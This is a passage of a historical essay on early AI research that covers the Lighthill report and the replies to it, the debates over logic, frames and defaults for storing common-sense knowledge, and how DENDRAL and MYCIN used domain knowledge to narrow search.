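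McCarthy objected that Lighthill was using "heuristic" in a non-standard way, since the word usually meant any device for reducing the explosion, wherever the device came from. Needham defined it similarly, as a way to avoid excessive searching by acting on guesses about where to look. But Needham's examples were closer to what Lighthill had in mind. One was to look for a letter from the Science Research Council in the file marked "SRC", and another was to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first. Neither rule always works, and each depends on knowing something about offices or railways.

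The difference in meaning matters because Lighthill's conclusion depends on the narrower one. If a heuristic is anything that narrows a search, then even if only heuristic methods work, we learn nothing about where a program's intelligence comes from. The set-of-support strategy, which ties every resolution step to the goal, narrows a search in any subject without using an expert's experience of geometry or keys. Lighthill needed to show that general devices like this one are not enough, and that programs succeed only when people add what they know about the subject.

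One of Lighthill's examples does not support his point. He wrote that a heuristic program for finding a path through a network needs to store a human estimate of how near each point is to the goal. But a program that plans road journeys can calculate the straight-line distance from each town to the destination, so nobody has to supply an estimate for each town. Needham pointed to a general theorem about such searches by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, who had proved that a certain way of using estimates always finds the shortest path, provided that no estimate is greater than the true remaining distance. The theorem applies to roads, puzzles and any other problem that meets its conditions. Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find, but he thought it wrong to deny that there were any.

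McCarthy disputed the chess example as well. The first chess programmers had also assumed that the knowledge lay mainly in the scoring formula. Experiments had since shown that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more. When a program blundered, it had usually overlooked a line rather than misjudged the position at the end of one. Later programs therefore concentrated on choosing which lines to examine, and often had simpler scoring formulas than the early ones.

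These replies weaken Lighthill's examples more than his general observation. The successful programs of 1972 did contain a lot of human knowledge about narrow subjects. One of his best examples was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Minsky and Papert, who did not want AI research cut, had reached much the same conclusion about the role of knowledge.

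Sutherland did not think it counted against AI that programmers supplied the heuristics. He argued that a good heuristic expresses a deep understanding of a subject in a form that helps to solve problems in it, and so is not an ad hoc trick. Researchers in category B, which he renamed "basic research", were trying, among other things, to find out how to write such understanding down and how a program can use it. Michie compared the category's robots to the wind tunnels of aircraft designers, because both were equipment for testing a theory. He hoped for a theory of intelligence that would connect the other categories as aerodynamics connects aircraft design with the study of birds.

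Another difficulty with Lighthill's inference is that people also get most of their know-how from other people. Minsky and Papert had written that much of what a person can do comes from the surrounding culture. We do not usually say that a chess player who learned from books has contributed only speed and reliability. If borrowed knowledge counts against a program but not against a person, the reason must be that the person can also extend it and find new heuristics without help.

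Lighthill's critics had little to offer on the problem of making a program create its own heuristics, and Sutherland admitted that no solution was in sight. McCarthy replied that Lighthill had missed the stage that had to come first. Researchers were still struggling to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all, and most believed they needed more progress on this before programs could make substantial progress in acquiring knowledge for themselves. Both sides agreed that no program could create its own heuristics, but they disagreed about whether this was a reason to stop the research or a problem for it to work on.

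A text from McCarthy's files, now archived online in SAILDART (1975), separates two kinds of difficulty. The explosion is a "heuristic" difficulty, and it is more likely to defeat a prover when the proof needs more steps. The "epistemological" difficulties are deciding what knowledge a problem requires, how to express it and which methods of reasoning to allow. A program that only checks proofs avoids the search, so researchers can use it to study the epistemological difficulties separately. The text predicts that once people can express human reasoning satisfactorily in a formal language, making programs produce it will be much less mysterious. This argument doesn't solve the explosion, but it gives researchers a reason to keep working with logic in the meantime.

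### Large knowledge bases

Lighthill argued that programs needed human heuristics, but he doubted that even these would be enough once a program had to know a great deal. His evidence was SHRDLU, which he admired and discussed in a long postscript. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks on a table. Classical theorem proving could resolve ambiguities in the sentences because the subject was so limited. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider subject.

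Sutherland called this argument obscure and almost an act of faith. He wrote that nobody could yet know how far or how soon suitable heuristics would make very large knowledge bases possible. This is a fair criticism of the certainty in Lighthill's forecast. One program running slowly on one small subject does not show how running time will grow on larger ones, and Lighthill had no measurements from a series of larger subjects. His definition counts all the ways to group the items of a knowledge base, but a program that can pick out the relevant items does not have to consider every group.

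But Sutherland had no example of a program that could pick out the relevant items from a very large store. He could cite programming languages that let a program call on a piece of knowledge when its pattern matched the situation, and newer ones that let a program take account of why an earlier attempt had failed. These tools were promising, but the programs written in them were small. Minsky and Papert had themselves said that SHRDLU would do less well outside its subject, and nobody had yet done the experiment needed to test these methods on a very large store.

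Lighthill had not put the argument to the people best placed to discuss it. Michie complained that McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson, Raphael and Robinson, the inventor of resolution, appeared in the survey's list of sources only because Lighthill had read their work, not because he had asked for their opinions. McCarthy noted that the survey named many authors but did not refer to specific papers, which makes it hard to check who "those most involved" in theorem proving were.

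More consultation would probably not have produced a strong defence of uniform deduction, since the replies contain little in its favour. Michie included "application of theorem-proving ideas in problem-solving" in a long list of the field's achievements, without elaborating. Longuet-Higgins thought it highly doubtful that work on logic by computer would make progress without attention to how people think. Lighthill himself expected better theorem provers to come from observing in much more detail how mathematicians prove theorems, which is close to what Minsky and Papert had suggested with their example about volumes.

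Sutherland, Lighthill's most determined opponent in the volume, was also its harshest critic of logic. He complained that Edinburgh's postgraduate course in AI, the only one in Britain, put too much emphasis on conventional mathematics and logic and failed to capture the subject as Americans understood it. He wanted young British researchers to study in the main American laboratories, above all Minsky's. He also held that knowledge was useful to a program only as procedures it could apply at the right moment, not as a static database. Lighthill had made a related complaint in a single sentence, calling a set of axioms an inconvenient form of knowledge for practical programs. Neither man treated the combinatorial explosion as the only problem with the logical approach.

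### The debate and its effect on funding

Lighthill defended his views in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973, against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy described one exchange in a note that is also in the SAILDART archive (1990). Lighthill had argued that general work on AI should have produced more applications by then if it was any good. McCarthy answered that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own subject was turbulence, replied that researchers should abandon that as well, which left McCarthy "completely floored". The BBC cut the exchange from its broadcast. McCarthy regretted the cut because viewers could have seen how readily Lighthill would give up on a science.

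The story rests on McCarthy's memory, seventeen years later, of an argument he took part in. But it fits Agar's account of Lighthill's principles, and it suggests that the combinatorial explosion was not the only reason for Lighthill's verdict. Someone who believed that good research must soon prove useful would have been impatient with category B even if its searches had been quick.

In August 1973 the editor of the SIGART Newsletter (1973), a bulletin for AI researchers, wrote that Lighthill's survey had adversely affected the field, especially colleagues in Britain. He recommended a reply by Hayes, which covered almost all the criticisms he had intended to make and more. Hayes had attacked uniform proof procedures only a year before, but he evidently did not accept Lighthill's view of AI. Nilsson and ten other American researchers had written to Flowers in May 1973.

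People still disagree about how much harm the survey did. Chilton Computing blames it for a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the council itself. WeAreSTS's *Should research into artificial intelligence be stopped?*, a podcast based on a lecture by Agar, mentions that some people consider it the cause of the first "AI winter", a period in which money and interest dried up. The timing fits, but the council was worried about costs before it approached Lighthill, and the guidance it gave him suggests that some of the doubts in the report predated it. Agar also cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that AI at Edinburgh had attracted hostility from other departments, which had heavy teaching loads while the AI researchers got a great deal of publicity and taught comparatively little.

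Lighthill's remarks on deduction probably played only a small part in any of this. He had put theorem proving in category A, which he wanted to continue in closer contact with its applications, and his main target was category B. The revival came in autumn 1982. A research meeting in September led to new money for "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In October, Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly improving Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In a letter that November, Lighthill wrote that the changes following his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

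## Why was a list of axioms held to be a bad way to store knowledge?

Lighthill also complained, in half a sentence and without an example, that even heuristic programs would have trouble using mathematical logic, because a set of axioms is "inconvenient for access by practical programs". Elsewhere in his survey, he called the "file structure" of a knowledge base crucial to how a program reaches and uses its contents. A set of axioms has no such structure. The order in which the axioms are listed doesn't affect which conclusions follow, although Davis and his colleagues had found that it could change the amount of work a program did by a factor of ten.

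The complaint can cover several problems, and solving one may not solve the others. Common sense may contain more facts than anyone could write down. A program may store the fact it needs but take too long to find it, or it may find the fact but have no procedure for using it.

### How many facts does common sense need?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had objected to McCarthy's axiom about "at", also doubted that anyone could supply a machine with enough facts. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could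 work out which meaning was intended.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, which he thought absurd, because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. If you know that a room contains exactly eight chairs, you also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for ever.

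This example supports the use of deduction. A program can store the number eight and a few rules of arithmetic, and derive any of the other facts when it needs them. Bar-Hillel accepted that people infer these facts instead of storing them, and that a machine might do so too. But he objected that nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would. A host expecting nine guests has to notice that eight chairs are too few, but has no reason to work out that there are fewer than 412. His argument about the number of facts therefore becomes one about when to use them. He was wrong to rule out every imaginable program, since language models now interpret his sentence correctly, but they learned to do so from text and not from a list of facts about pens.

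Minsky thought that the number of facts a program has to store was manageable. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 book, quotes an estimate that Minsky made in 1968. Minsky supposed that a person knows the uses and properties of a few thousand objects, and perhaps hundreds of facts about hundreds of people, thousands about tens of people and tens about thousands of people. He could find fewer than ten areas in which someone knows more than ten thousand things. He concluded that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited unconvinced readers to multiply the figures by ten.

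The estimate later grew to a few dozen million items. *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a section of Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine*, allows about a million items for each important realm of life, and it is easy to think of a dozen such realms but hard to think of a hundred.

All these figures are guesses from introspection, but even the largest is small for a modern computer. Thirty million sentences of a hundred characters each would fit on a phone. Writing them would be harder. One person writing a sentence a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years to write a million and 250 years to write thirty million. A large team could do it in a reasonable time, and the Cyc project later attempted something similar.

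Dreyfus replied that, even if human knowledge is a collection of facts, Minsky's estimate leaves out the hard part, which is arranging a hundred thousand facts so that a program can find the ones it needs in a reasonable time. Minsky had himself recognized this difficulty, writing that it takes immense effort to build a workable thesaurus for even one field, and that any classification scheme can make it hard to add concepts its builders had not thought of.

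Dreyfus allowed that researchers might one day solve this problem. They were working on "associative memories", which find an item by its content, and on programming tricks such as hash coding, which calculates an item's location from the item itself. If facts were all that a program needed, it might eventually be able to consider only the few relevant ones in each case.

Dreyfus didn't believe that facts alone were enough to understand a sentence. In Bar-Hillel's story, the usual sizes of pens and boxes show that "the box was in the pen" refers to a playpen. If someone whispered the same sentence in a James Bond film, it could well mean that a tiny box was inside a fountain pen. The facts about size are the same, but their significance depends on the situation. Dreyfus made a similar point about McCarthy's premise that a man is "at home". A man in his back garden is at home without being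 in his house, and a man who owns a house but has not yet moved his furniture in can be in the house without being at home.

A logician can handle each of these cases by adding another axiom, for example by writing separate axioms for being inside a house and living there. Dreyfus's examples therefore do not prove that such knowledge is impossible to formalise, but they show that a short premise such as "the man is at home" relies on much unstated knowledge, and that counting obvious facts is likely to give too low an estimate.

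### Minsky's case against bare axioms

Minsky (1974) gave the fullest statement of the complaint about storage, two years after Lighthill's survey. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, he proposed a new way to organise knowledge and explained in the last section why he thought logic was inadequate. He objected to any system that completely separates statements about the world from the general rules for reasoning with them, not just to first-order logic. He wrote that nobody had made such a system work with a realistically large set of statements.

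Minsky argued that a program needs information about how to use each fact and when not to, as well as the fact itself. He illustrated this with the rule "do not cross the road if a car is coming". If the program has to prove that no car is coming before it crosses, it will stay on the pavement, because there is usually no such proof. It should instead spend a limited time trying to prove that a car *is* coming and cross if it fails, which is roughly what people do when they look right and left.

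More knowledge makes the proof even harder to find. Once the program knows about hidden driveways and racing cars, it has to rule them out too. If it reads in a physics book that intense fields can bend light, it may have to consider whether a mad scientist has built an invisible car. All of this is true or at least possible, but a person crossing the road sensibly ignores most of it. Minsky wrote, "We need to represent 'usually'!" He thought a program would eventually have to weigh the risk of being killed against the need to get anything done.

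Minsky saw no basic difficulty in adding probabilities to represent "usually", but he distrusted numbers as a basis for further thought, because a number does not preserve the considerations that went into it. A program that stores only a risk of 2 per cent cannot use that number to choose between looking again, listening and walking to the next crossing.

His next objection concerns monotonicity, which means that adding an axiom can allow new conclusions but never removes an old one. Suppose a program has axioms stating that every train to Leeds stops at York and that the 9:15 is a train to Leeds, so it concludes that the 9:15 stops at York. Then someone tells it that engineering work has diverted today's 9:15, which will not stop at York. A person would drop the earlier conclusion, but in ordinary logic it still follows, and so does its opposite.

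Contradictory axioms cause worse problems than one wrong answer, because a resolution prover works by finding a contradiction and can therefore "prove" anything from them. Someone could repair the first axiom to read "every train to Leeds that is not diverted stops at York", but the program would then have to prove that a train is not diverted before it could conclude anything about where the train stops, which is the same difficulty as with crossing the road.

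Monotonicity also makes it hard to tell a program what to ignore. Minsky wrote that if we add axioms about which conclusions are irrelevant, the system still produces all the unwanted conclusions, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". This is true if the program treats the new sentences like any others. But McCarthy had proposed in 1958 that heuristics could be sentences that a separate procedure reads to choose the next premises. A sentence such as "do not use facts about cooking when planning a journey" would then affect what the program does without cancelling any conclusion. Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, argued for extending logic in ways like this instead of abandoning it.

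### The trouble with "near"

Minsky's clearest example of a fact that needs instructions is the rule that if A is near B, and B is near C, then A is near C. People often reason this way. If the bakery is near the station and the hotel is near the bakery, we expect the hotel to be near the station.

Consider a road with 101 houses, 50 metres apart. The program starts with 100 facts, each stating that a house is near the next one along. It applies the rule once and concludes that house 1 is near house 3, which is reasonable. If it keeps going, it concludes that house 1 is near house 101, five kilometres away. It can derive that the two houses are near each other for all 5,050 pairs on the road. If the last house is near the first house of another road, the conclusions spread there too, until the program has concluded that everything is near everything else. The rule produces a great many sentences,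 most of them false.

Minsky considered using grades of nearness. Next-door houses would be "near-1", and two near-1 steps would make houses "near-2". If two steps of the same grade always make the next grade up, five grades reach 16 houses, or 800 metres, and then the chain stops. But house 4 is three doors from house 1, which takes one near-1 step and one near-2 step, so the program needs further rules for mixed grades. The scheme also sets the same limit for someone driving a car and someone carrying a piano.

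One could also define "near" as "within 500 metres". Houses 1 and 11 are then near each other, and so are houses 11 and 21, but houses 1 and 21 are not. This solves the problem by giving up the rule. Bar-Hillel would probably have approved, since he had told McCarthy that a similar rule about "at" was false. But the program then needs the actual distances and a suitable limit for each purpose, because 500 metres is near for a walk to the shops but not for reaching a light switch.

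Minsky wanted to keep the rule but restrict its use. The program might apply it up to three times in a row, and more only if it had a "good excuse". An ordinary axiom cannot express this restriction, because logic lets a proof use a rule any number of times. Minsky had no solution of his own and knew of no convincing one. He complained that nobody had properly explored such restrictions because people had so completely accepted the separation of facts from reasoning.

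Minsky concluded more broadly from such cases that an intelligent program need not be consistent. He told a story about a famous mathematician who was warned that one more logical step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and who replied, "Ah, but I shall not take that step." Minsky thought much ordinary knowledge is about when to stop, including when an approximation is no longer safe. He has a strong practical point. Many people would have to write a million facts, and they would almost certainly contradict one another somewhere, so a system in which one contradiction allows every conclusion is badly suited to storing them. But a program that tolerates contradictions still needs some way to decide which of two conflicting statements to act on, and Minsky did not provide one.

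### Facts as procedures

Hewitt's language Planner already offered an alternative to bare axioms, in which the programmer stated with each rule how the program should use it. A "consequent theorem" works backward, like the Micro-Planner advice "to show B, try to show A". An "antecedent theorem" works forward, so when the program learns that A is true, it also records B.

The choice of direction is decisive in Moore's example, the rule that a person is Jewish if his or her mother is Jewish. A program that uses the rule backward to find out whether Ada is Jewish checks whether her mother is, then her grandmother, then her great-grandmother, and may never stop. A program that uses it forward starts from a stated fact, perhaps that Ada's grandmother is Jewish, concludes that Ada's mother is Jewish and then that Ada is, and stops. The opposite is true of the rule about "near", since working forward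 on the road would immediately generate all 5,050 pairs. Always working forward or always working backward will therefore suit some rules and work very badly for others.

Planner also let a program act on a failed search, as in Minsky's example of crossing the road. Because a rule can be a small program, a programmer could add a counter to the rule about "near" that stopped it after three steps.

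Winograd's SHRDLU, a program about toy blocks, was the main demonstration of these ideas. Winograd put his view in the title of his thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*. As Lighthill describes it, Winograd used one programming language for events on the table and another for analysing sentences. The program objected to impossible or ambiguous orders, and answered questions about what was on the table or had been there earlier. Such a program can store knowledge about clearing the top of a block as instructions: look for anything on the block, move it somewhere else, and repeat until nothing is left.

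SHRDLU's blocks were an unusually favourable case because its store described everything on the imaginary table. If a search found nothing on a block, there was nothing on it. A program crossing a real road cannot rely on its records like this, because a car may be coming that isn't in them. A failed search then only justifies a guess. How good the guess is depends on how carefully the program searched, and somebody still has to specify how long the search should last.

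Procedures also have a drawback that axioms do not. The programmer has to foresee how the program will use each fact, which McCarthy's advice taker was meant to make unnecessary. From the axiom "every train to Leeds stops at York", a program can deduce that a particular train to Leeds stops at York, or that a train that does not stop at York is not going to Leeds. The consequent theorem "to show that a train stops at York, show that it goes to Leeds" covers only the first deduction. The programmer has to write another rule for the second and remember to change both if the timetable changes.

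The choice between facts and procedures became one of the main disputes in AI in the 1970s. Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, compared programs partly by how easy the knowledge in each form was to understand. Sutherland had sided with procedures but, as Hayes had pointed out, Planner still relied on deduction. Planner's success with blocks is good evidence that a program needs instructions for using its facts, but much weaker evidence that it should contain no axioms.

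### Frames

Planner attached instructions to individual rules. Minsky thought the units of knowledge should be larger. He proposed that memory consists of "frames", structures that each describe a typical situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the things that normally belong to the situation, and conditions on what can fill each slot. For example, one slot might require a person. Most slots contain a default, an assumption that the program uses until it learns something more specific. The frame also holds information about how to use it, what is likely to happen next, and what to do if that doesn't happen.

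Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, used a story from Eugene Charniak, a former student of Minsky's, to show what such a frame is for. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to the shop for presents. Janet chooses a kite, but Penny tells her that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. The story never says that the presents are for Jack or that the kite would be a present, but small children understand both. A program with a birthday-party frame could fill these gaps using the default that guests bring presents for the child whose birthday it is.

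Frames were meant to help programs both find and use facts. When a program recognises a birthday party, it retrieves the facts about cakes, candles and presents together and can ignore the rest. If a million statements are divided into 10,000 frames of 100 each, a program that combines statements only within one frame has 4,950 pairs to try, instead of about 500 billion. A frame's defaults express Minsky's "usually", since the program can drop a default when it learns otherwise.

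But the program first has to choose the right frame out of 10,000. Minsky proposed that it guess from partial evidence and then check the guess. A frame for a cube, for example, might contain a note that a certain face should be visible, advice to move to the right if it is not, and a suggestion to try the frame for a box lying on its side if the match fails. The program can thus use a failed guess to decide where to look next, and it finds a replacement frame through a network of links between frames.

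Dreyfus had already criticised a proposal of this kind by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wanted programs to use a tree of contexts, with narrower contexts inside broader ones. To recognise a social gathering, we look at what people are wearing and doing, and ignore the number of insects in the room and the shape of the clouds. According to Dreyfus, we can do this only because we already know we are in some broader kind of human situation. A program would have to recognise that broader situation too, from features whose relevance depends on a still broader one, and so on without end.

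This argument assumes that a program must identify the relevant features before it can start. Minsky's program would start with a guess and correct it, as people do when they walk into the wrong meeting and soon realise it. That makes the regress less serious, although the program still needs a good first guess. Dreyfus considered another answer, in which people carry over their sense of what matters from one moment to the next, starting with the responses they are born with. He thought this only shifted the problem to explaining how children learn, and he noted that nobody in AI was working on that.

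The biggest weakness of Minsky's proposal was its lack of evidence. He admitted that he often described structures without specifying the processes that would use them, and that he wrote as if it were obvious how the parts of a frame are attached, when it was not. He had no running system with thousands of frames, so nobody knew whether a program could choose the right one quickly.

### What logic could borrow

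In "The Logic of Frames" (1979), Patrick Hayes replied to Minsky that most of what a frame contains, apart from its defaults, can be rewritten in first-order logic. The birthday-party frame becomes a set of axioms, such as "every birthday party is for some person" and "every guest at the party brings a present". Each slot becomes a relation between the party and something else, and each condition on a slot becomes a statement about what can stand in that relation.

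Hayes's translation shows that frames and axioms have largely the same meaning, but Lighthill and Minsky had complained about access. A telephone directory with its entries shuffled contains the same information but is almost useless. So the translation doesn't show that a plain list of axioms would work as well as frames, though it does show that programs using logic can also have the benefits of packaging, because nothing in logic prevents a program from storing the axioms about birthday parties together.

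Some researchers had already found better ways to arrange logical formulas. Critics often compared axioms unfavourably with semantic networks, in which the program stores concepts as points and follows links between them to find related facts. Moore points out that Sharon Sickel and Robert Kowalski had built similar links into theorem proving. In a system that Sickel described in 1976, each point is a formula, and each link joins two formulas that the program can combine and stores the variable replacements that make them match. These links contain everything the program needs, so it does not have to store the formulas' structure separately.

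Moore concludes that a graph like Sickel's is at least as good as most semantic networks for finding relevant information. It may be better, because the facts it links always match, whereas a program that follows a link in a semantic network can still find that the facts don't match.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a program with a list of axioms must search the whole list to find one that fits. But it would not have helped much in the earlier search for the keys, because the useless facts about the neighbour's kitchen fit the rule about what is in what, and the graph would link them to it. The graph shows which formulas can be combined, but Minsky's complaint was that the program also needs a way to choose which of them should be.

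Defaults were harder to translate into logic than the rest of the frame. A new fact can remove a conclusion drawn from "Guests bring presents, unless we know otherwise", but classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Around 1980, several people developed non-monotonic logics, which allow conclusions to be removed. McCarthy proposed circumscription, Raymond Reiter developed default logic, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle published another version.

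These logics can make a description of the world much shorter. *Some Mathematical Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Doyle, 1981) gives the example of a family of 50 whose typical member has 20 features, such as a big nose and red hair, and whose members each differ from the typical one in a single way. A full description takes 1,000 statements. With defaults, it takes only 70, of which 20 describe the typical member and 50 give the exceptions. Doyle wrote that, in the experience of AI researchers, any substantial description of the world needs many defaults.

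Default rules require extra computation. Before using a rule that holds "unless we know otherwise", a program has to establish that it cannot prove the exception from everything in its store. That search may never end, so a practical program has to stop after a while and assume that there is no exception, as in Minsky's example of the road. Defaults can also conflict. If trains to Leeds normally stop at York and Sunday expresses normally do not, the program needs some way to decide whether a Sunday express to Leeds stops there.

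Doyle described deduction with circumscription as intractable in general, although Reiter had found a simple method that gave the desired results in many cases. A program also had to check which of its earlier conclusions still held whenever it learned a new fact. Doyle noted that, with the methods of 1981, this could mean examining an arbitrarily large number of conclusions even if none of them changed.

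## Did programs built on heuristic knowledge escape the explosion?

Lighthill and the critics at MIT agreed that successful programs relied on know-how about a particular subject. Lighthill's model of success was DENDRAL, a program for analysing chemicals that Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues at Stanford University had been developing since the mid-1960s. DENDRAL is a good test because chemists can count the exact number of possible answers to each of its problems.

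### How DENDRAL narrowed its search

DENDRAL's main evidence for how the atoms in a molecule connect was a mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and records how common the fragments of each weight are. The chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind, but the number of ways to connect them grows explosively with the number of atoms. Amines are compounds in which carbon groups attach to a nitrogen atom. An amine with three carbon atoms and no rings or double bonds, for example, has four possible structures. With ten carbon atoms there are 1,238, and with twenty there are 14,715,813.

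In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg describe the basic method as generating candidates and testing them. The program's Structure Generator lists every chemically plausible structure once, and its Predictor calculates the spectrum each candidate should produce and compares it with the real one. This worked for some small molecules, such as the amino acid threonine, which has 1,758 possible structures, 238 of them chemically plausible. A crude check against the spectrum left two, and the Predictor ranked the correct one first. The method broke down on larger molecules because "the generator is too prolific and the test is too expensive".

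The designers therefore added a planning stage, which examines the data before the generator starts. For amines, it begins with 31 possible fragments around the nitrogen atom and tries to rule each one out. Buchs, Delfino and colleagues explain the rules in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*. In one fragment, the nitrogen carries two methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens) and a third carbon atom that leads to the rest of the molecule. Amines tend to break just beyond that third carbon, which would release a piece of weight 58. So the program keeps this fragment only if the highest peak in the spectrum is at 58 and no other sizeable peak appears in the upper half of the weight range. The generator then treats each surviving fragment as a single atom.

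The program could also use data from a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which shows how many methyl groups a molecule has. The table gives the number of candidates left at each stage for four amines. The counts for tri-n-hexylamine come from Buchs and colleagues, and the others from Feigenbaum and colleagues.

| Amine | Possible structures | Left by the mass spectrum | Left when NMR data are added |
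|---|---|---|---|
| Di-isopentylamine | 1,238 | 109 | 16 |
| Di-n-heptylamine | 48,865 | 646 | 1 |
| Tri-n-hexylamine | 2,156,010 | 240 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

The last compound has two methyl groups on its nitrogen atom and an unbranched chain of 18 carbon atoms. The mass spectrum left 1,284,792 candidates, which is exactly four times 321,198, the number of shapes a group of 17 carbon atoms can take. The spectrum had evidently narrowed the part around the nitrogen to four possibilities but gave no information about the shape of the rest. The NMR data showed only one methyl group away from the nitrogen. Every loose end of a carbon chain in such a molecule is a methyl group, so the chain could have no branches, and only one structure fitted.

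The mass spectrum narrowed the possibilities much further for tri-n-hexylamine, which has three separate chains of six carbon atoms. It gives the weight of each chain, and short chains have few possible shapes. In each chain, the five carbon atoms beyond the one next to the nitrogen can be arranged in only eight ways.

These reductions are enormous, and Buchs and colleagues report that the right answer was always among the remaining candidates in their tests on 91 amine spectra. But many of the test compounds had unbranched chains, which are easy to identify by counting methyl groups. For di-isopentylamine, which has branches, 16 candidates remained. Much of the reduction also came from using the second instrument. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that, with the mass spectrum alone, human experts could do no better than the program.

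### The same chemistry in a different form

In 1968 Feigenbaum suggested a kind of "law of nature" that programs become less powerful as they become more general, so a program gains power from information specific to its task. DENDRAL seemed to confirm this. Its designers estimated that its specialised methods solved some amine problems up to 30,000 times as fast as its most general ones. Feigenbaum later claimed more broadly that a program's performance depends more on its knowledge than on its method of inference.

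Goldstein and Papert came to a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, writing that the whole field had moved from the power strategy to the knowledge strategy. Papert had favoured that move since 1970, so their account is better evidence of how far the idea had spread than of whether it was right.

DENDRAL's own history suggests that the thesis needs qualifying. The Predictor already contained a general theory of mass spectrometry, and the designers first tried to control the search by using it to check every partly built structure. This failed partly because each check was slow and there were too many of them. The theory was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the generator started at the centre and worked outward, so the theory gave the least guidance early in the search, when guidance mattered most.

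The planning rules for amines restated the same theory as tests to apply to a spectrum. Feigenbaum and colleagues compare the two forms to "first principles" and "cookbook recipes". Much of the gain therefore came from putting knowledge the program already had into a form it could use before the search began. Minsky made a similar complaint about bare axioms, although here the unhelpful form was a working program.

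Some of the recipes came from another program, the Planning Rule Generator, rather than directly from a chemist. The designers chose a part of the theory, and the program deduced from it the rules for amines, ethers, alcohols and two families of sulphur compounds. The amine results that Feigenbaum and colleagues published used rules of this kind. The contrast between deduction and heuristic knowledge is therefore less sharp than the critics made it, because a program can do the slow deduction once, in advance, and store the conclusions as heuristics. The generator also weakens Lighthill's claim that people supplied all the intelligence, though people still supplied the theory and decided which part of it to use.

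The explosion returned whenever DENDRAL was given molecules from a family for which it had no suitable rules. Nitrogen forms three bonds where oxygen forms two, so there are many more amines than ketones or ethers with the same number of carbon atoms. Simply extending the methods that had worked for ketones and ethers was "grossly inadequate", and the designers had to write a new planning stage. Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote that the program was an expert on some families of molecules but performed "as a novice, or worse" on most of chemistry.

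### Getting the rules from people

In their DENDRAL memo *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) call obtaining knowledge from chemists one of the project's biggest bottlenecks. There was no organised theory of mass spectrometry to copy from a textbook, only general principles and a great many exceptions.

The memo includes a condensed dialogue between a chemist and a programmer who are trying to write rules for ketones. The programmer doesn't know the chemical terms, and the chemist has trouble explaining one of the reactions step by step. At their second meeting, the chemist remembers two facts he forgot to mention at the first. The program also predicts a double rearrangement of atoms instead of a single one, because the programmer misunderstood the rule. Each meeting took one or two hours, and the rules covered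 one simple, well-studied family.

The work went faster after the group separated the chemical knowledge from the routines that used it. They put the rules for the planning stage in a table, so the chemist could change an entry and rerun the program several times in one session. This separation greatly helped people who had to keep correcting the facts, though Minsky later objected to separating facts from reasoning.

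The effort did produce a useful program. In a small trial, Buchanan and colleagues gave the same problems to DENDRAL, graduate students and a postdoctoral chemist. On one problem, the program found the right structure, two students included it in short lists of candidates, and the postdoctoral chemist missed it. On another, the program missed the right structure and the postdoctoral chemist narrowed the answer to two candidates. The program took two to five minutes per problem, while the chemists took 15 to 40. The trial was too small to rank them, but it suggests that the program was about as good as trained chemists within its speciality.

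### Medicine and computer orders

Stanford researchers soon applied the same approach to medicine. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules, which stated what a doctor could conclude from particular signs and test results. Like Planner's consequent theorems, these rules worked by backward chaining, starting from the question of whether a certain organism was responsible. When no rule could settle a condition, the program asked the doctor.

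MYCIN reasoned by chaining rules together, which is a form of deduction. Each rule had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion, so the program could act on evidence that fell short of proof. Its search stayed manageable because the subject was narrow and the chains of rules were short.

In a blinded evaluation published in 1979, specialists in infectious diseases judged treatments for patients with meningitis without knowing whether MYCIN or a doctor had chosen them. They rated MYCIN's choices at least as highly as those of the Stanford specialists in the comparison. This is strong evidence for Feigenbaum's thesis, because MYCIN's expertise lay in its rules, while its inference method, backward chaining, was simple and well known. But the evaluation covered only meningitis, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

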